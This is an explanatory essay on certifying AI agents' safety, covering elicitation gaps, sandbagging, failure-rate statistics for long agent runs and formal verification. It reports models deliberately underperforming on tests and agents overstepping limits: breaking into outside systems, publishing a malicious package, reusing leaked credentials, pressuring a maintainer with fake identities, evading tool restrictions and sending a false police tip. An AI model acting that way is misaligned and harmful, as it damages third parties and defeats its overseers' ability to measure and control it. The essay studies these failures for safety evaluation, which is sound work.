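The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and the most that anyone could get it to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, which are programming errors that let data spill into the wrong part of a computer's memory. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies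 a model with tools and organizes its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

More recent examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other is adapted to the provider's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had earlier used these two features to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score comes from ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and the adapted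 score comes from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | Test | First setup | Better setup | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 38.3% | 4.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 1.4 |

The factors are smaller for the newest models partly because no score can exceed 100 percent. Even within the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. It scored 62.7 percent at the highest setting and 17.5 percent at the low one, but 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off. A tester who tried only the low setting would have greatly underestimated the model. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

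According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers it fair to test a model with general settings that are available to every customer, but not with software built to solve the benchmark. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but a certificate of inability needs a stricter one. It must consider the highest score anybody could get by any means, because an attacker is free to build special software.

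### A certificate from March 2026

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of its games and frontier models scored below 1 percent, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A lab could truthfully have signed this:

> In March 2026, no frontier model we tested scored above 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. We make no claim about other setups or later models.

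That statement is still true, because it only records a test. The broader claim that frontier models can't play such games soon became false. ARC Prize's results list GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent on July 9, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent on July 24 and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent on September 2. A one-year certificate with a limit of 1 percent would have been wrong within about four months.

A certificate about a single model could last longer, since a new model doesn't change the weights of an old one. But GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.8 to 38.3 percent with the same weights and two settings any customer could use. Nobody could have known in March how much the models of that time would gain from later setups. An agent can also become more capable through its tools. With web access, the coding agent might pass the hard part of a breakout to a stronger model.

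A certificate of inability should therefore expire when the model gets new tools or settings, when customers become able to train it further, or when it gains access to a stronger model. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument raised the related objection that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to strengthen abilities whose absence its argument relies on. They wanted DeepMind to explain what behavior would show that the argument no longer held.

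### Deliberate underperformance

These scores are informative only if the model was trying. A model with evaluation awareness could recognize a test of dangerous skills and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. This possibility weakens the main appeal of an inability argument, which is that it shouldn't depend on the model's dispositions.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Looking only at answers failed when a model convincingly imitated the mistakes of a weaker one. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument likewise objected that it did not prove the absence of underperformance, and that behavioral tests alone were not enough.

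Further training worked much better. Taylor and colleagues could restore the sandbagging models' full performance with a single correct demonstration of the task. This training rewards the model for assigning high probabilities to the tokens of a correct solution. A model needs only a small change to show a skill it already has, but otherwise it has to learn the skill first. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

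That ambiguity is less of a problem for an inability argument, because the lab wants the highest score it can get and can use it whatever caused the increase. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends training of this kind for tests of hacking skills. It argues that a scheming model could resist the training only after a sudden, large jump in capabilities, and that the trend across earlier models in the same family provides some evidence against such a jump.

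Barnett and Thiergart reply that the method works only where people can supply correct examples. The lab can train its agent on every known way of breaking out of a sandbox, but not on a flaw that no human has discovered. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples, but it does need some successes to reward, and a model that deliberately fails every time provides none. The auditing game also used models that researchers had trained to underperform, so its results may not carry over to a model that learned to underperform in another way.

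### Limited upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but when it fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they elicited its full ability. The model could still succeed with better scaffolding, more training, or in-context learning, in which it picks up a missing skill from the text it reads during the task.

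They make a partial exception for misuse by humans. Testers then only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous skills, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights. Being better than human attackers isn't enough for a model that acts on its own, because the model may use skills that no human has drawn out.

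One reply is to settle for a weaker bound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends that developers document their elicitation, submit it to independent review and set their thresholds conservatively. With a stated budget for elicitation, the lab could write:

> Four engineers spent ten business days trying to make the agent solve our breakout exercises, and they could train it further. It solved at most 5 percent of them. We believe a real breakout would require the ability to solve at least 50 percent.

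This leaves a tenfold safety margin. Judging by the table, that would have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol's gain but not for GPT-4 Turbo's 14-fold gain. The margin is thus a judgment based on past gains, and it covers only people with resources similar to the testers'. Barnett and Thiergart are right that this isn't a true upper bound, but it is still useful to a customer whose likely attackers have less time and skill than the four engineers.

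The lab also has to fix the threshold in advance. Anthropic, for example, judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Graders had estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Nobody can calculate how far below the threshold the model was without that number.

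A test also needs tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, the outside evaluator METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with these tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

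An evaluator can still give a judgment and state its basis, as METR (2026) did in its findings on Mythos 5.2, published the same month. METR wrote, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development, and gave no probability or upper limit. It dated its observations to September 23 and said they rested on API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. In its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR also reported that it had ten business days of access and used five tasks, and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold.

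Outsiders and developers can disagree about whether a capability is absent even when the outsiders have far more information. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive internal data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

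## Certifying agents that run for hours or days

The lab in the running example can repeat almost any test thousands of times because each run costs ten cents, but it loses that advantage when a single run lasts a day. In September 2026, Anthropic analyzed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work, and the longest contained about 2,000 actions. A lab that wants to certify such an agent will have few runs to count, and counting actions instead doesn't make up for the small number of runs.

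### Inputs that the agent creates for itself

Most of an agent's input comes from the user in a short run but from the agent's own earlier actions in a long one, because every command changes a file or returns a result that the next command depends on. The lab can still draw starting tasks at random from the operating domain, but it can't draw the thousandth input of a run in advance, because that input doesn't exist until the agent has taken 999 actions.

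In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. It reached the internet at action 30 and soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It succeeded after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, one of them leaked its access credentials, and the model used these to get into a security company's live database. No tester could have listed those credentials as an input beforehand, because the model got them only by publishing the package.

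Some failures also appear only late in a run, so shorter tests would miss them. An internal research model worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine shut down, as scheduled, after 24 hours. The model then searched for the missing target and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked only the intended target for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.

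Replaying recorded conversations gives useful forecasts for single replies, but a replay that starts in the middle of an old transcript tests the new model on a history that another model produced. To see the histories the new model would create, the lab has to let it work from the first instruction to the last action, so each complete run counts as one observation. The lab can choose the starting tasks independently, even though the steps within each run depend on earlier ones.

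### Why steps don't count as separate tests

Suppose the agent completes 100 runs of 10,000 steps each, and the grader finds no deletions. If the million steps were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3 deletions per million steps. But steps within a run resemble each other, so the correction for grouped runs applies, with each run as a group of 10,000 steps. A ρ of only 0.1 reduces the million steps to about 1,000 independent ones, and a ρ of 1 reduces them to 100. The upper limit on the rate per run is 3 percent whatever ρ is, because the lab has observed 100 runs.

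Anthropic's experiments suggest that the steps of a run are strongly connected. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. When the reminder came right before the next action, the model stopped in 90 percent of the replays. It stopped in 55 percent when there was one turn in between, and in 40 percent when there were three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

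A lab that ignores such connections may try to predict the failure rate of long runs from short ones. If steps are independent and each fails with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − q)^T. For q = 1/10,000 and T = 2,000, this is 18 percent. A lab that saw 1 percent of 100-step runs fail would make the same prediction for 2,000 steps, since 1 − 0.99^20 is also 18 percent. But the short runs may have failed because the agent always goes wrong early on 1 percent of tasks. Then only 1 percent of the long runs would fail, and the prediction would be 18 times too high. Or the agent may take most of its harmful actions after the intended route has failed, as Opus 4.7 did. The short tests would then contain few such harmful actions, and the true failure rate for long runs could be far above 18 percent.

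Recovery complicates the calculation further, because an agent may drop a bad plan before causing any damage. Suppose the agent starts a bad plan in one step out of 1,000. By the formula, 86 percent of runs with 2,000 steps contain at least one bad plan. If the agent drops 99 of every 100 such plans in time, independently of each other, only 2 percent of the runs end in damage.

However, the decision to stop may not be independent from one moment to the next. The internal research model eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5 percent of the replays. If every stretch of ten actions gave it a new 5.5 percent chance of stopping, about 94 percent of the replays would stop within 500 actions. If instead the replays that didn't stop within the first ten actions never would,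 94.5 percent would continue the attack indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

### What long runs cost

Suppose each of the coding agent's runs takes a day and costs 100 dollars, and the agent does 10,000 runs a day instead of 10 million short ones. At 3.65 million runs a year, a target of one expected deletion a year allows a rate of 2.7 × 10^-7 per run. To support that rate, the lab needs about 11 million test runs without a deletion. They cost 1.1 billion dollars, the same as the 11 billion short runs did, because the test must still include as much work as the agent does for all customers in three years.

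Long runs make the biggest difference to modest claims, which are cheap to support when runs are short.

| Limit on the rate per run | Clean runs needed | Cost at 10 cents a run | Cost at 100 dollars a run | Time for day-long runs, 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 | $30,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $300,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | $300 million | 8 years |
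| 2.7 in 10 million | 11 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 billion | 30 years |

### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

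Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval of 10 to 36 percent. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.1 to 15 percent, so the two overlap.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs, but most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Treating the 19 actions as separate failures would count one agent's plan many times.

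The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The true interval is therefore wider. If this dependence halved the effective sample, to about four failures in 21 runs, the interval would run from 5 to 42 percent.

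Even the wider interval applies only to exercises like these. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. But agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

If a certifier excluded runs in which the agent took its real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did, the exclusion could remove every failure from the count. When Anthropic recreated the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5's reasoning described either the network or the people on it as fake in every run where it did severe harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating runs with that mistake about real targets as important evidence of misalignment. In their simulations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it said, when asked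 directly, that an attack would harm real people.

### One set of incidents, many failure rates

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

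The failure rate depends on which of these numbers is used as the denominator. The table also includes UK AISI's test and Anthropic's simulation, which count somewhat different harmful actions.

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Trials with the event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transcript in the wide search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
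| Evaluation runs in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 runs in UK AISI's test | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's simulation | 150 | 123 | 4 in 5 |

The simulation gives the highest rate partly because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behavior. But the rates from Anthropic's searches alone differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same break-ins. With seven events in 481 million transcripts, the Clopper-Pearson formula would allow a lab to write:

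> We are 95 percent confident that our models break into outside systems in fewer than one of every 36 million transcripts.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to test its defenses with open internet access. Hardly any of the 481 million transcripts resemble that use, and the rate there could be closer to one in five. The bank might still find the certificate reassuring. It has no way to find out which row of the table applies to it, because the certificate omits its operating domain.

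If the domain is vague, a lab can also lower the failure rate without improving the model. Anthropic's wide search included the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts, so one run can appear as several transcripts. A lab could similarly raise the total by adding millions of harmless short runs. Suppose that each day the coding agent does 10 million quick edits and 10,000 day-long jobs, and makes ten unrequested deletions, all in the long jobs. The rate is about one in a million over all runs but one in a thousand for the long jobs. An honest lab would certify a separate limit for the long jobs.

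The numerator is also uncertain, because a search can miss cases. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Failures nobody had listed

A lab can count only the kinds of events it has already identified. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of the break-ins, and none of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added three scenarios based on the 2026 incidents to its standard tests, but it expects other gaps remain.

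More unexpected behavior came to light a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

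*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that models also filed visa forms during tests. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified and considers them much less severe than the break-ins.

None of these actions is an unrequested deletion, so the coding agent could send a false tip to the police every day without violating its certificate. A broader event, such as any action the user would strongly object to, would include the tip, but graders would disagree more often about what counts. The lab could also sort unintended actions into kinds and use the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate how often a new kind will appear, as Böhme did with paths through a program. Someone would have to read a random sample of runs closely enough to notice behavior they weren't told to look for.

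### Teams of agents

A customer may give one task to several agents, with one of them coordinating the others. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that such teams could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, even when every agent had gone through alignment training. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the effect that makes bystanders less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having the coordinator publish a safety specification did.

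A certificate for one agent doesn't extend to a team of copies. Suppose a single agent notices a dangerous command nine times out of ten. Five agents that checked independently and just as carefully would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if each agent notices it only three times out of ten because it leaves the checking to the others, all five would miss it 17 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one agent working alone.

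A certificate that a single agent can't do something doesn't extend to teams of agents. Srinivasan and colleagues cite evidence that teams exploit previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents do.

For a team of agents, one run is all the work that follows from the user's instruction, whichever agent does it. A change in the number of agents or their roles should end the certificate, just as a change of model does. UK AISI's agents began to cooperate without anyone planning it, so even a certificate for single agents should state what one agent can leave behind for another to find.

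### Making long runs easier to certify

The simplest option is to limit how long a run can last. The lab can then test runs of the full length customers can use, and it can do more of them because each is shorter. A limit of 700 actions would have ended Opus 4.7's run and the internal research model's before either attacked an outside system. Mythos 5 would already have tried to register email accounts and find money for a phone number by that point, but it would not have published its package.

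But customers with longer jobs will start a new run where the last one ended, carrying over its files and half-finished plans. If a job takes five runs, the lab should test and count all five together. The agent also needs a way to stop before the limit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but the command didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outside system. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working exit in replays, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

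Restricting tools can rule out some events whatever the agent tries to do. UK AISI is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. Anthropic had intended to isolate those tests, but a configuration error prevented it. Suppose the coding agent's sandbox fails in one run out of ten million, and the agent deletes outside files in 1 percent of those runs. Those failures would add 3.65 expected deletions a year, so the certificate also has to cover the sandbox, and mathematical proofs about the agent's surroundings could help with that. Restrictions also make the agent less useful, and customers may switch them off.

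Periodically clearing the agent's memory could weaken the momentum effect, because a copy without the history may notice evidence that the original explained away. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result without its history, they judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1 percent that way.

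Long runs already include partial resets, because software replaces the transcript with a summary when the transcript grows too long. The effect of these resets is hard to predict. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run at many points to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility fell to almost zero after one summary and jumped to about 40 percent after the next. A summary could also drop the user's warning not to touch a certain folder. A reset doesn't change anything outside the agent's memory. UK AISI's later agents had no memory of the earlier runs, but they still found the accounts.

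Finally, the lab can save the state of a run at a critical moment and continue from there many times. This skips hours of uneventful work and lets the lab test what changes the agent's behavior. In replays that started after Opus 4.7 had found the real company, it interacted with the company's site 69 percent of the time. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. These figures apply only to runs that reach that point, so the lab still needs whole runs to estimate how often that happens.

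Suppose the coding agent starts working outside the folder the user named in 10 out of 10,000 full runs, and that deletions can happen only after that point. The upper limit on the share of runs that reach this point is 17 in 10,000. The lab saves the state at that point in each of the ten runs, continues 300 times from each saved state, and sees no deletions. If the 3,000 continuations are independent, at most one in 1,000 leads to a deletion, and the overall limit is 1.7 in a million. If the outcome is already fixed in each saved state, the lab has only ten observations, and the upper limit on the share of such cases that lead to a deletion is 26 percent. The overall limit is then 4.4 in 10,000, slightly worse than the 3 in 10,000 from 10,000 clean full runs without any replays. To do better, the lab would have to collect more saved states, which requires more full runs.

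## Proving a property for every input

A mathematical proof can cover untested inputs because it deals with a whole set of inputs at once. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding up every pair. Formal verification uses such proofs to show that a system meets a specification for every input in a defined set.

Ideally, a lab would prove that the agent in the running example never makes an unrequested deletion. No lab can do this today, partly because the network is too large and partly because nobody can define "unrequested" mathematically. But a lab can prove useful properties of the ordinary software that carries out the agent's commands.

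### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Much verification research deals with networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x), y = h1 + h2.

Suppose y is a danger score, and someone wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. They can't test every x because there are infinitely many. Interval arithmetic instead calculates the range of values each neuron could produce over the whole range of x. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid for every x but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, h1 and h2 would both have to be 1 at the same x, but h1 is 1 only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = −1.

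Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Linear bounds give the same answer without splitting, because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Therefore

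y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

Verifiers that only calculate bounds are incomplete. They return either "proved" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean that the property is false or that the bound was too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample, so with enough time it always reaches an answer. But each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of pieces. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, advise aircraft on when to turn. Each has only 300 ReLUs, but splitting on all of them could produce up to 2^300 pieces, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers use tight bounds to avoid most of the splits.

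*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never splits, proved only 544 properties.

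The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and the problem was whether limited changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label. Some proofs covered every state of a simple control task, but those networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Even questions about single pictures can take too long. In a separate experiment, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 such questions about six classifiers and left 2,994 unanswered.

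Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The tool in fourth place did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN once. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on an actual computer. A lab that relies on a verifier should ask for proofs that an independent program can check. The competition's organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

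### Limits on what a verifier can decide

One set of competition problems shows why verification is hard even for simple networks. Edoardo Manino, one of the organizers, built it from 3-SAT logic puzzles, in which the solver must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each network input stands for one of these values. Half of the network calculates whether the conditions hold, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1, so the network can produce a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution.

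A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Those puzzles are NP-complete, so a fast method for them would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, and nobody has found one. Since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network, the search for counterexamples to ReLU properties is NP-complete too. This applies to the hardest cases, and α,β-CROWN's results show that many practical cases are easier.

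A language model with fixed weights, a bounded context and fixed-precision arithmetic is a finite function. Its properties are decidable because a computer could in principle try every input and calculate the probability of every output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, it is undecidable in general whether a network accepts at least one input, but decidable when the input length is bounded. Fixed-width arithmetic has a similar effect, but the calculation may still be extremely long.

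GPT-2 Small reads up to 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10^4814 possible inputs of full length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, query a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole domain, because any input it skips could be the exception. A verifier that reads the weights can rule out many inputs together, as the bounds on y did, but it then has to solve the NP-complete problem.

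Random sampling is another obstacle, because the last step of a standard language model, softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software rounds tiny probabilities to zero or cuts off unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing, including a command that erases the user's disk. The claim that p(x) is zero for this command on every input is then false. At best, the lab could prove that p(x) stays below some small number on every input.

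The limits are stricter for agents. An agent can store notes in files and write and run programs, so with unlimited memory it can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This applies to deletions because, for any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and deletes a file if P ever finishes. A verifier that could always determine whether such an agent deletes the file could also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a construction of this kind and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues.

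Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle. But a one-terabyte disk has 2^(8,000,000,000,000) possible states, far too many to check.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A lab can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof, though this excludes some safe programs. It can also put a gate between the agent and the computer that checks each request before it takes effect. The gate can block the deletion when the request arrives, without predicting whether P will finish. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* summarizes a result by Ray that such gates can enforce roughly those rules whose violations they can detect from the requests so far. A gate can therefore enforce "delete nothing outside this folder" but not "delete nothing the user still needs", because the requests don't show what the user needs.

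### How far proofs about language models have got

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved how accurate a very small transformer was across all its possible inputs. The model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. Its task was to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 of these models and ran them on every input. On average, the models were right 99.92 percent of the time.

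They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the models worked. Each model attended more to larger numbers and copied the number it attended to most. This let the researchers check only inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about the rest. The resulting proof needed about four million times less computation and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. A proof that needed 16 times less computation than that one guaranteed only 70.2 percent.

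These rate claims have no sampling error, but they are weak. The 95.3 percent proof allows failures on up to 4.7 percent of inputs, while the coding agent's target failure rate is 2.7 × 10^-10. The bound is loose because the researchers could not explain parts of the network. A proof has to allow for the errors from these parts combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

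Such errors grow quickly with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes a model's activations at many layers as combinations of simpler features. If e(l) is the limit on the error after layer l, then

e(l) = K(l) · e(l−1) + t(l),

where K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t(l) is the new error that arises there. With K at 10 and t at 0.01, the limit grows from 0.01 after the first layer to 11.11 after the fourth. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but none for the model as a whole.

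Other researchers prove that a small part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for some behavior. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join an image classifier and one of its circuits into a single network that feeds both the same picture. A verifier then proves that their outputs stay close for every picture in a continuous region. Circuits that other methods chose by sampling stopped matching the classifier after tiny changes to the picture.

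Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained exact results by changing the model. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, he removed operations that were hard to verify and replaced some attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, with short programs. He could then prove that a circuit with three connections picks the right closing quotation mark in 1,280 fixed prompts, and that small changes to its internal numbers don't alter the choice. Only the second result needed a proof, because running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have established the first. Somani stresses that the results apply to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model.

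Researchers can also certify a neighborhood around one input. A model turns each token into a list of numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculated whether an attention head would keep attending most to the same token if all these numbers changed slightly, in models with up to 355 million parameters. However, the radius was only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest input with a different token, so the neighborhood contains no other text that a user could type. Beyond the first layer, the certificates also rely on an error estimate from samples, so they are not full proofs.

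*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used neighborhoods based on paraphrases to bound how far simplified stand-ins for individual layers can differ from the layers themselves, in GPT-2 and four models with one to two billion parameters. The paper treated each layer separately because its verifier can't follow a paraphrase through a whole model. GPT-2 also changed its prediction of the next token for 21 percent of paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym, so a lab could not prove that such a model is insensitive to synonyms even with a better verifier.

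| Source | Model | Property | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,300 parameters | Picks the largest number at least 95.3% of the time | All 16.8 million |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million parameters | Limited error within one layer | Text from a dataset |
| Hadad and colleagues | Standard image classifiers | Circuit's output stays close to the network's | Regions around chosen pictures |
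| Somani | GPT-2 size, rebuilt | Circuit picks the right quotation mark | 1,280 prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 355 million parameters | Attention head keeps its main target | Region around one text, with no other text in it |
| Ladner and Althoff | Up to 2 billion parameters | Limited difference between a layer and its stand-in | Regions around paraphrases, one layer at a time |

None of these results covers the behavior of an unmodified, widely used language model on everything its users might type.

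### The specification problem

Even with faster verifiers, a lab would need a specification that is definitely true or false for every run, and "the agent does no harm" is not precise enough. Whether deleting a file does harm depends on whether anyone still needs it, and whether the user requested the deletion depends on what they meant by "clean the folder". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that harm and causation are not easy to formalize in general, although theorists have proposed definitions.

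The lab could train a classifier on runs that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, then try to prove that the classifier would rate every possible run of the agent as harmless. Even if the proof succeeded, a run that destroys a year of work would satisfy the specification whenever the classifier mistook it for harmless. The lab would then need to know how often the classifier makes that mistake on runs nobody has seen, which is the same problem it had with the agent.

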